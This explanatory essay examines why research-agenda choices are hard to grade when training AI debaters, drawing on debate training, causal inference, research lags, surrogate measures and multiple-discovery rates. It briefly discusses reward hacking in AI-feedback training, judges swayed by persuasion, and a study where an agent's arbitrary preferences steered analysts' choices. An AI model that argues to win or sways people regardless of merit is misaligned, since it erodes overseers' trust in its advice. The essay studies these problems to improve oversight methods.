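# Delayed, sparse and counterfactual feedback on research-direction decisions, and what it means for training AI debaters

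## What is being graded, and how does a debate produce a training signal?

A research-direction decision is a choice of which research agenda or strategy receives people, money or computing power. A company's head of research makes one when she moves thirty people from one approach to another. A funding agency makes one when it opens a programme in one field but not in a neighbouring one. Deciding how to run a single experiment is a smaller decision, and the result usually arrives within hours or weeks. It can take years to learn what an agenda was worth, and nobody learns what the rejected agenda would have produced, because it was not carried out.

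AI systems already do much research work, but people still make these choices. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any of four leading AI laboratories relied on AI agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. That may change. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes a hypothetical AI system inside a company, one copy of which helps developers brainstorm, prioritise and design research directions. The system would be trained by debate, a procedure in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge whose decision sets their reward. The sketch considers tasks that each take five to fifteen days of human work, and it excludes questions that depend on value judgements. Choosing a whole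 agenda is much harder, mostly because the choice is difficult to grade.

### Questions with an answer key

A competition mathematics problem comes with a reference answer, so a program can grade a model's final answer without relying on anyone's opinion. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) chose mathematics for this reason when they trained debaters at Google DeepMind for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where one model's grades are used as another model's reward.) They left the reference answers out of the debaters' reward and used them separately to measure how often the judge was right.

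Grading a choice among experiments is messier but still manageable. Kanke had six models read recent papers on language processing, propose small experiments in batches of five, and rank each batch before anything ran. A separate AI agent then attempted all 415 proposals, with at most 45 minutes of computing time for each. Kanke could therefore compare a model's top-ranked proposal with the ones it had ranked lower, though three AI auditors still had to judge which results were valuable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also keeps grading manageable. It fixes the task and the scoring method in advance, and compares each result with the best attempt by human experts who had the same computing budget.

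Nobody can do this with agendas. Trehan and Chopra (2026) made the closest attempt so far in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*. They gave eight large language models (LLMs) a research goal, the results to date and two possible next directions, one recommended in the source paper and the other taken from a similar paper. The models picked the source paper's direction, whichever order the options came in, for between 45 and 67.5 per cent of the 80 pairs. In a small pilot with a looser procedure, ten people picked it in 61 per cent of their answers.

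Trehan and Chopra don't claim that a model that scores 67.5 is better at this than one that scores 45. They are right not to, because the authors' preference is a reference point, and nobody knows which of the two directions would have paid off. They also don't use citation counts, which take years to build up and reflect the prestige of the laboratory and the journal as well as the quality of the work.

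Expert graders don't obviously solve the problem either. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked doctoral candidates and AI models to compare machine-written study proposals with condensed versions of papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. The newest models did well on study design. The human graders didn't consistently agree on whether the question was worth asking, which makes their grades a poor substitute for an answer key. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, count steering a body of research among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

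### How an argument becomes a reward

Debate as a training method goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, written at OpenAI. They were worried about tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. An amateur can't tell whether a champion's move in the board game Go is any good, but she can watch two strong players fight it out to the end and then count the score. They wanted something similar for questions in ordinary language, and their game runs as follows:

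1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, but after four short statements the choice depends on one point that she can assess.

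A win has to be converted into a number before a model can learn from it. In the version Kenton and colleagues use, Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a weaker AI model acts as judge. They run the judge eight times on the same exchange. Alice's reward, r, is her share of the votes, and Bob's is 1 − r, so a 6–2 split in Alice's favour gives her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Alice and Bob are the same model under different instructions, and the judge stays fixed. Before the next batch of debates, reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make the kinds of statement that received more reward more likely.

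The procedure works the same way when the question is which of two research agendas a laboratory should fund. Alice argues for agenda A and Bob for agenda B. Six of the eight votes go to Alice, and the model becomes slightly more likely to argue as she did. But nobody has done the research yet, and it may be years before anyone can say whether A was worth funding.

### What the verdict should stand for

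Irving and colleagues base their case for trusting such a verdict on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy and the verdict is evidence about the truth, even when the judge knows much less than the debaters. They suggest telling the judge to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". On that reading, a verdict should reflect what the judge would conclude after thinking the matter through, more than her first impression.

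Researchers can test this on questions whose answers they already know. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 that used questions from a book of physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One person defended the right answer and another defended a worse one, and the aim was for judges to pick correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. The researchers wanted puzzles with clearly one right answer, but several promising ones gave them trouble because somebody preparing the dishonest side found a fairly reasonable case for it. A question like "Which agenda should we fund?" would not have met that requirement.

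Irving and colleagues also point out that debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the result. Debating a research agenda is arguably worse, because the result doesn't exist yet at the time of the debate, and the debaters are as ignorant of it as the judge.

Debaters can still argue about a research direction's odds of success and how much a success would matter. They can ask whether earlier attempts failed and whether a key step contradicts something already established. A judge can check at least some of these points. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point so that an opponent can attack overconfidence, though they concede that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge. They also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. Because the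 outcome doesn't exist yet, a verdict on a research direction could at best reflect decision quality, meaning how good the choice was given what anyone could know when making it.

Real verdicts may not get even that far. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with the help of an AI agent. At several points the analyst had to choose between two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, participants went along with the agent 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Since the coin flip was unrelated to the options' merits, something else was influencing the participants. They heard only one advocate, and in a debate an opponent might have cancelled much of the effect. Still, the result is good reason to treat the judge's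 opinion and the quality of the decision as separate quantities until somebody shows that they coincide.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians have a convenient notation for the rest of the problem. Write Y(A) for what the world gets if the laboratory chooses direction A, and Y(B) for what the world gets if it chooses B. The value of choosing A is then

Y(A) − Y(B)

which is also the counterfactual impact of the choice. Y(A) covers everything that happens in the world where the laboratory picks A, including anything another team achieves by working on B. If the laboratory picks A, then Y(A) eventually comes into view and Y(B) never does, so nobody can do the subtraction.

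Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, credits Jerzy Neyman with introducing the formal use of potential outcomes in 1923, for randomised experiments. We can observe only one of the potential outcomes in each case, a limitation that Paul Holland later named the fundamental problem of causal inference. It applies even to a simple question like whether an aspirin cured a headache, because nobody can both take the tablet and not take it.

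Medical researchers can't observe a drug's effect on any one patient, but they can estimate its average effect by giving it to a random half of a large group and comparing the averages of the two halves. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, warn that having many patients isn't enough. If one patient's treatment can affect another's result, each of N patients has 2^N potential outcomes instead of two. Laboratories affect each other all the time, since they read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. If ten laboratories each choose between two directions, each laboratory has 1,024 potential outcomes, and we observe only one of them.

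Research-direction decisions are poorly suited to this sort of inference in almost every respect. The outcome comes months to decades after the choice. A single organisation makes few choices of this size, so there is little to average over. Money and talent influence both which direction people choose and how well it does (confounding). The rejected alternative usually leaves no result to compare with.

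### One laboratory, two directions

A made-up example keeps these quantities apart. A laboratory can fund one direction. Direction A succeeds with probability 0.10 and is then worth 100 units. Direction B succeeds with probability 0.60 and is then worth 10. Failure is worth nothing either way, and the units can be whatever the laboratory cares about. The expected values are

A: 0.10 × 100 = 10

B: 0.60 × 10 = 6

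so A is the better choice, by 4 units on average, although it fails nine times out of ten. This assumes that the laboratory wants the most value on average and can afford to come away with nothing. One that will close without a success in the next three years might quite sensibly prefer B.

Suppose, generously, that some observer could see both worlds, and that the success of one direction has no bearing on the success of the other. Four things can happen:

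| Direction A | Direction B | Probability | Y(A) − Y(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | 0.06 | +90 |
| succeeds | fails | 0.04 | +100 |
| fails | succeeds | 0.54 | −10 |
| fails | fails | 0.36 | 0 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is 4, as it should be. But even an observer who could see both worlds would see A, the better choice, come out ahead only 10 per cent of the time and behind 54 per cent of the time.

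Now let Alice argue for A and Bob for B, and consider what a reward might track.

The reward could track the judge's opinion. It would then be available immediately, but it would depend on what persuades the judge. Suppose Bob says that direction A will probably fail. This is true but doesn't settle which direction to fund. A judge who dislikes long shots may still give him six votes out of eight, in which case Alice receives a reward of only 0.25 even though she defended the better choice.

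The reward could track decision quality, in which case Alice wins every time, because her option has an expected value of 10 and the other has 6. Anyone training an adviser would want this reward. Computing it requires the two probabilities and the two payoffs, which are given in the example but which no real laboratory has. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for transportation officials, also separates good decisions from good results, using the example of poker, where the right play often loses the hand. The guide describes the right play as the one most likely to win, even at 51 per cent. That rule works when the stakes are equal, but here it would wrongly select B.

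The reward could instead depend on the eventual outcome. If the laboratory funds A, then nine times out of ten Alice gets no reward, and that result arrives years late. It isn't clear what Bob should get in that case. One option is to reward him when A fails, but B would also have failed in 40 per cent of those cases, and nobody will ever find out which ones. If the laboratory funds B, it succeeds six times out of ten, and Bob is then rewarded for having argued the worse side.

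## How long do research outcomes take, and can an earlier measure stand in?

How long research takes to produce a result depends on which events one counts as the start and end. Almost no one has measured this for whole research agendas. Researchers have instead measured delays for weapons, prizes, drugs, patents and national productivity, and most of their estimates fall between five and thirty years.

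### Working back from finished technologies

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense studied whether its research spending was worthwhile. Teams of specialists compared 20 recent weapon systems and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris missile, with their predecessors. They traced whatever was new back to the events in which someone had an idea and first tested it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) describes 710 of these events. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to go from conception to use in a weapon system. Some of the basic research that scientists had done purely to extend knowledge took 20 years or more.

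The teams had little chance of finding much longer lags, because they counted only work done after the Second World War. Critics complained about this, and the National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of research with no application in view, commissioned TRACES (1968) as a reply. TRACES looked at civilian technologies and set no 20-year limit. According to a comparison of the two studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), 30 per cent of the research events with no application in view happened at least 30 years before the innovation, and 70 per cent happened at least 20 years before. For research aimed at an application, 22 per cent happened at least 30 years before, 38 per cent at least 20 years before and 62 per cent at least ten years before. Interpolating gives a median lag of about 25 years for research with no application in view and about 15 years for research aimed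 at one.

Each agency got an answer that suited it, which is a reason for some caution. TRACES let each team classify events as it saw fit. Hindsight found fewer events more than five years before a system's development, so a longer window might not have added many, but its teams relied on people's memories and old files, which are also sparser for earlier years. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine suggests that a 50-year window would probably have given basic science a significant role in several of the same weapons. Both studies also started from technologies that worked, so neither shows how long a funder should wait before giving up on an agenda.

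### Prizes, productivity and patients

The two dates are easier to find for the Nobel Prize. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) compared the year laureates published their winning work with the year of the award. The table gives the shares of prizes that came quickly and late.

| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 |
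|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

Some of this delay is the time it takes to find out whether an idea is right. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s, experimenters found it in 2012, and the Nobel Prize followed in 2013. Some of the delay may just be a backlog of discoveries waiting for a prize. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* quotes one researcher who thinks breakthroughs may be arriving faster than the committees can reward them, while Santo Fortunato, one of Becattini's co-authors, thinks big discoveries are becoming rarer. The committees can still move fast, and they rewarded work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR after eight years. The rules all but exclude dead scientists, so the longest lags never enter the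 data.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimated the economy-wide effect of research from changes in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War. As Matt Clancy explains in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, they found 218 unusually large changes and read the documents behind each one to exclude those that policymakers had made in response to the economy. A 1 per cent increase in the stock of government research eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 per cent. For civilian research, the gain became clear only 8 to 15 years after the change in funding. They found little lasting gain from defence research within 15 years, though they say it may take longer to appear.

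Patents come sooner. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* reports an average gap of about eight years between a scientific paper and its use in a clean-energy patent, up from five in the 1980s.

In medicine, the commonly quoted time from research to practice is 17 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers and found that three of them reached this figure by measuring different parts of the process. One had added together averages from separate studies. A crisis can shorten the process considerably. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses why a vaccine might take 17 months instead, but that figure counts from the start of research on the new virus and leaves out the earlier decades of work on vaccines.

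Research yields a lower return when its benefits take longer to arrive. For British research on heart disease, Morris and colleagues report that the yearly return from better health falls from 13 per cent to 6 per cent if the assumed lag goes from 10 years to 25. A patient funder can budget for that, but it is harder to plan for how little anyone learns from a result that arrives so late.

### Why a late result teaches so little

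In reinforcement learning, credit assignment means working out which actions were responsible for an outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli et al., 2023) defines it as estimating a function that takes a situation, an action and a goal, and returns the action's influence on reaching the goal. Credit assignment is easy when the reward immediately follows the action, but when a thousand other actions come in between, the reward alone gives almost no information about which actions mattered.

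AI agents already face this problem on tasks that take hours. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software benchmark on which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments that models read and write) per task. The only reward comes at the end, and some common training methods give every token the same credit for it. When an attempt fails, one wrong command in the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of good ones after it.

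An agenda involves far more steps than that. The Hindsight report found 100 to 150 post-war contributions to most of the weapon systems it studied before the teams stopped looking. If 100 independent decisions contributed equally to the variation in a result, the original choice of direction would explain 1 per cent of it. The choice of direction surely matters more than the average hire, but the result doesn't show how much more. Most of the other contributions also come later. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's article in *Science*, reports that only 10 per cent of the innovations behind the new weapons existed when engineers designed the previous generation, 10 to 20 years earlier.

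Counterfactual impacts can also add up to more than the total value produced. Suppose that a missile worth 10 units needs both a new fuel and a new guidance system. If either is missing, the missile is worth nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of 10, and the two impacts add up to 20. Any split of the reward between the fuel team and the guidance team is a convention.

Engineers can get around this problem with a software agent by rerunning it. If they can restore everything to how it was before the third turn, they can try a different command there and compare the two results. Zhang shows that averaging such comparisons gives an unbiased estimate of the command's effect. Without the ability to restore the earlier state, even the sign of the effect can be impossible to determine. Zhang's proof of this applies quite directly to laboratories. Suppose the head of a laboratory picks direction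 A whenever she has a certain hunch, which is half the time, and picks B otherwise. She never writes the hunch down, and every project succeeds. If A would always have succeeded and B would have failed whenever she had the hunch, A is better by half a success per project. But B is better by the same amount if it would always have succeeded and A would have failed whenever she didn't have the hunch. The records would be identical in both cases, however many projects she ran.

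Another difficulty is that what we are trying to learn about keeps changing. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a mild version of this in reinforcement learning, where the value of an action depends on what the model will do next, and training keeps changing that. Engineers cope by taking small steps and holding a copy of the model fixed for a while, but nobody can keep a research field from changing for five years.

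METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks are largely software. If that rate held for five years, time horizons would double about 17 times, a roughly 100,000-fold increase. This is not a forecast, since the trend may well break, but even four doublings would mean tasks 16 times as long.

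Suppose Bob wins a debate in 2026 by pointing out that direction A would need fifty engineers for three years. Somebody else pursues A anyway and succeeds in 2031, because by then AI agents do the engineering. It would be a mistake to train a 2031 model to repeat Bob's argument, because A no longer needs fifty engineers, and also a mistake to train it to distrust the argument if it was sound when he made it. Meanwhile, a laboratory that makes one such choice a year has made several more without knowing how the first turned out.

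### Where the wait gets shorter

In some fields AI has greatly shortened the wait for research outcomes. A proof checker can verify a formal proof without waiting for mathematicians to digest it. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Software is similar, because tests can compare a new program with the old one. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. A direction whose whole value lies in a proof or a working program might now have a known outcome within weeks. But a proof checker can't shorten the wait to learn whether the theorem is useful.

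Elsewhere, the wait may move to a later stage of research. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for a study published in *AI in Science* in September. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when earlier stages get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. These are the scientists' own impressions, but they make sense, because getting ideas faster doesn't shorten a clinical trial or a five-year materials test. Asking a model to simulate the result would be quick, but it would only give a forecast of the outcome.

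### What an early measure has to do

If the outcome comes too late to use, we can try an earlier measurement that predicts it, which statisticians call a surrogate. Doctors use one when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting to count strokes.

The biostatistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, worked out when this is safe. Write Z for the option chosen, S for the early measure and Y for the later outcome. The central condition is

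P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

In other words, once you know the early measure, knowing which option produced it doesn't help you predict the later outcome. This is much stronger than requiring the early measure to predict the later outcome, because the early measure has to account for the whole effect of the choice.

A single measure rarely does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several, as follows:

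1. Take older cases in which both the early measures and the final outcome are known.
2. Use them to estimate the average final outcome for each pattern of early measures.
3. Apply that estimate to new cases in which only the early measures are available.
4. Compare the average prediction for the new cases that received one option with the average for those that received the other.

"The Surrogate Index" combines short-term outcomes to estimate a treatment's long-term effect. In a job-training experiment in California, employment over the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

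The method requires that the option be as good as randomly assigned among the new cases, that the early measures together satisfy Prentice's condition, and that they predict outcomes in the new cases the same way they did in the old ones. All three requirements are hard to meet for research directions. Laboratories don't choose directions at random, and if outcomes take 15 years, the older cases in step 1 are projects that began by 2011, with 2011's tools.

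Prentice's condition can fail badly even if the past is a perfect guide and the choice is random. In the earlier example, a laboratory chooses between A, which is unlikely to succeed but would bring a large benefit, and B, which is more likely to succeed but would bring a small one. Suppose the early measure is whether the project has a publishable result within two years.

| | Direction A | Direction B |
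|---|---|---|
| Chance of an early result | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average value if there is an early result | 30 | 7 |
| Average value if there isn't | 5 | 2 |
| Expected value overall | 10 | 6 |

An early result is good news in both directions. Now suppose that the laboratory's records contain equal numbers of projects of each kind and don't distinguish between them. Past projects with an early result were worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 7 = 11.6 on average. Those without one were worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. The surrogate predictions are then

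A: 0.2 × 11.6 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 5.84

B: 0.8 × 11.6 + 0.2 × 4.4 = 10.16

so B looks better by about 4.3 units, when in fact A is better by 4. The early measure predicts success in both directions and still picks the wrong one, because it contains no information about how large a success would be.

The laboratory could fix this by keeping separate records for each direction, but a new direction has no records. It could also add an expert's estimate of how much a success would matter. That might well help, but the laboratory would again be relying on somebody's opinion.

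### Early citations

Citations are the most convenient early measure of research, and universities and funders already use them. They may be adequate for ordinary papers. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) analysed 22 million papers and found that citations to most of them peak early. They estimate that for nearly 90 per cent of the papers, yearly citations had already dropped steeply from their peak. A count after five years probably captures a good part of such a paper's final total.

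The trouble is with "sleeping beauties", which are papers that hardly anyone cites for a long time and that then become popular. Earlier researchers had defined them with arbitrary cut-offs. Ke and colleagues instead draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year, and add up how far the paper falls short of the line along the way:

B = sum over years t of (line at t − citations in year t) ÷ max(1, citations in year t)

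A paper with no citations for ten years and then a peak of ten in year 10 falls short by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, so B = 45. That would put it in the top 1 per cent, though the highest scores run into the thousands. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, now a standard statistical method, rose sharply in 2002, and those of the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics did so in 1994. No natural gap in the scores separates sleeping beauties from other papers, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree.

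These examples are somewhat less dramatic than they look. Of the 15 highest-scoring papers, 13 began to be cited heavily between 1994 and 2007, which suggests that something changed in scientific publishing or in a few fields around then. One of the high-scoring statistics papers introduced Fisher's exact test, which statisticians were using long before the paper was widely cited. But the growth of the literature can't fully explain the high scores. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers while preserving their order in time, no paper scored above 30, whereas one real physics paper scored 1,722.

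Prentice's condition fails if the kind of research still predicts later success once the early count is known, and there are good reasons to think it does. Among the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, about 80 per cent got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Ke and colleagues also found that physics, chemistry and mathematics produce more than their share of the top cases. Useful work can be overlooked early too. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) reports that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry and engineering are application-oriented. In one study reviewed by Morris and colleagues, a paper introducing a new statistical technique to medicine took four to six years to collect 25 citations, while an article explaining techniques could collect 500 in the same time.

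So early citations might be good enough for comparing large batches of ordinary papers within one field. When used to compare two agendas, they will tend to favour work that explains existing techniques over work that invents a new one, and work whose users are already in the field over work whose users are outside it. A model trained to predict early citations would learn the same biases.

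## Would someone else have made the discovery anyway?

The value of a laboratory's choice of direction depends partly on what other teams would have found anyway, so the laboratory couldn't judge it even with a perfect surrogate that revealed at once what the direction would produce. If a rival would have made the same discovery two years later, the world got it only two years sooner because of the laboratory. The laboratory deserves far more credit for an identical result if nobody else would have made the discovery for forty years.

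Outsiders can rarely see how close rival teams were to the same discovery, but Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that they can in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals make researchers upload each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, an archive that keeps it secret until publication, usually for two to six months. If two teams upload structures of the same protein before either is public, neither can have copied the other's finished work.

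In one of these races, the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University were both working on the structure of the same pair of bound proteins. Leiden collected its data seven months earlier, but Irvine uploaded its structure a week sooner. Irvine's structure became public on 19 June 2013 and Leiden's on 21 August. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and collected 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in a less prestigious journal and collected 39. A reward based on citations would credit Irvine with all 52, even though Irvine's choice of this project made a structure public only about nine weeks sooner.

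Citations also depend on who won the race. When the two laboratories were evenly matched, the winner got about 55 per cent of their combined citations. The winner's share was 65 per cent when a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, but only 46 per cent when the obscure one won. These shares don't measure how much later the discovery would have come if it had been left to the loser.

### From lists to rates

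In *Multiple Discovery*, Ione (1999) defines the term as two or more people independently, and often simultaneously, arriving at a similar theory or invention. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Bell and Gray filed for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 such cases. Lists like theirs suggest that once existing knowledge comes close enough to an idea, several people are likely to have it, so the discovery would probably be made without any one of them.

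The sociologist Robert Merton extended this argument in 1961 with more than 260 cases, holding that accumulated knowledge makes discoveries more or less inevitable. As Brian Potter (2025) recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Merton also noticed that scholars had been independently rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century. Dean Keith Simonton later spent a decade searching by hand and found 1,434 cases.

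These lists show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often. Potter makes the same point about inventions, while noting that there are too many examples for multiple invention to be very rare. To get a rate, we would also need to count the discoveries that only one person made, and nobody compiles lists of those.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several estimates of the rate of independent discovery. The oldest comes from a 1966 survey in which Hagstrom asked 1,947 scientists and mathematicians whether anyone had beaten them to a result. Sixty-three per cent said this had happened at least once, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project, so he doubles the second figure to about 2.5 per cent per project. That is roughly consistent with the first figure. At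 2.5 per cent per project, a scientist would need about 39 projects to have a 63 per cent chance of being beaten at least once, which is high but not implausible for a productive career. The survey probably misses some cases, because scientists who are beaten to a result may drop the project and no longer count it as current.

Hill and Stein's figure looks similar. They examined about 67,000 projects from 1999 to 2017. Just under 5 per cent of them were in a race, and a team had a 2.9 per cent chance of losing to a rival between upload and publication. Clancy takes this as support for a rate of 2 to 3 per cent. But the 2.9 per cent covers only the few months in which the archive keeps a structure secret. If that period lasts four months and the risk is constant, the yearly rate is

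1 − (1 − 0.029)³ ≈ 0.085

or about 8.5 per cent. The figure also leaves out rivals who hadn't finished. When Hill and Stein extended their search, they found 1,778 losing projects whose teams had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure, compared with 979 whose teams had. And since the archive contains only about 30,000 groups of similar proteins, many of the 67,000 projects must have been follow-up work on known structures, which nobody could scoop in this sense.

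So rivals in structural biology are much closer than the 2.9 per cent figure suggests. But the field is unusually easy to race in, because everybody knows which proteins remain unsolved and each has one right answer. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where two papers on the minimum wage can differ so much in method and setting that the earlier one doesn't scoop the later one.

Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, tried to count simultaneous ideas by finding technical terms that first appeared in their collection of papers between 2007 and 2011. Clancy reports that 3,488 of these terms appeared again in a later year, and that for 197 of those (5.6 per cent), more than one paper introduced the term in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so he thinks 2 to 3 per cent is closer to the truth.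 Painter and colleagues then focused on five terms that appeared in every later year, including "chromatin" and "exome". Of the 22 papers that introduced them, 19 shared no author with any of the others and didn't cite one another. However, chromatin was discovered well before 2007, so the method counts how often several papers bring an existing idea into a field at once, which is easier than coming up with the idea.

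Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together, inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a medical database with 29.3 million papers, so fewer than one paper in a thousand belongs to a pair. The method is good for finding examples of simultaneous discoveries but gives a poor estimate of how common they are, since both papers need at least five citations and three later papers must cite them together in text that a computer can search. Hill and Stein point out that it also misses races in which one team took most of the citations or the other gave up. The pairs it does find are open to dispute too. Bikard notes in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that two people can have exactly the same idea without reaching it in the same way or describing it in the same words.

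US patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the patent office awarded a patent to whoever had invented something first, even if somebody else had applied sooner, and it opened an "interference" case when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, which Clancy divides by about 6.3 million patents to get 0.02 per cent. This count misses some reinventions, because inventors who find an existing patent usually don't apply, and those who don't find it may simply be rejected. Clancy therefore also counts rejections, and estimates that at most 8 per cent of patented inventions are reinvented over the following decade, or about 0.8 per cent a year. He puts little weight on this figure, because some rejected applicants had copied the invention and some people who reinvented it never got far enough to apply.

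These estimates measure different things, and the high ones come from fields where duplicates are easy to recognise. None of them tracks whether someone else would have made a discovery in the following decades, because once somebody publishes a result, few people try to find it again.

### What a yearly rate implies

Clancy gets around this by extrapolating. Suppose a laboratory drops a project and each year there is a constant chance p that someone else makes the finding. Then

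P(nobody makes it within n years) = (1 − p)ⁿ

and the average wait is 1/p years. At 2.5 per cent a year, the chance that nobody makes the finding within 20 years is 0.975²⁰, or about 0.60. At 10 per cent a year it is about 0.12.

| Yearly chance that someone else makes the finding | Chance that nobody does within 20 years | Average wait | Credit, discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.85 | 125 years | 27 years of benefit |
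| 2.5% | 0.60 | 40 years | 19 years of benefit |
| 10% | 0.12 | 10 years | 8 years of benefit |

Two discoveries that each bring the world one unit of benefit a year, for ever, are equal successes when measured by outcome. But suppose the chance that someone else would have made the discovery in any given year was 2.5 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second. On average, the first discoverer then gave the world 40 units of benefit it would otherwise have missed, and the second only 10. Discounting narrows the gap because it gives less weight to distant years, but the first still deserves more than twice the credit.

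Rivals can also change which direction is better. In the earlier example, the long shot A was better than the safer B by 10 units to 6, but the laboratory had no rivals. Suppose that if A's discovery is possible, other teams have a 10 per cent chance of making it each year, and that for B's discovery the chance is 2.5 per cent. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a permanent benefit is worth about 34 years of benefit today, so getting there first captures about 8/34 of the value of A's discovery and 19/34 of the value of B's:

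A: 0.10 × 100 × 0.23 = 2.3

B: 0.60 × 10 × 0.55 = 3.3

B is now the better choice. A debater who knew the laboratory's probability of success and payoff for every direction could still argue for the wrong one if she ignored what other researchers might discover anyway.

The calculation is reliable only if the yearly chance of 2.5 per cent is right and stays constant. That figure is per project, and Clancy notes that if a project takes two years, the yearly chance is about half as large and the chance that nobody makes the finding within 20 years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. The yearly chance might also grow over time as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or shrink as they lose interest. If a new tool such as AI agents made attempts easier, and the yearly chance rose from 2.5 per cent to 10 per cent after the first five years, the chance that nobody makes the finding within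 20 years would fall from 60 per cent to 18 per cent.

### Are important discoveries different?

Merton's famous cases and the low rates for ordinary papers could both be right if important discoveries attract more people. A fair amount of evidence suggests they do. In Hill and Stein's data, papers from races averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other papers. In a subsample built around races where one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, the chance of losing the race between upload and publication was 8.1 per cent instead of 2.9. Later citations could partly reflect the attention a race attracts. But in a companion study, which Clancy describes, Hill and Stein predicted each protein's importance from what scientists knew before starting work, and the more promising proteins again drew more teams.

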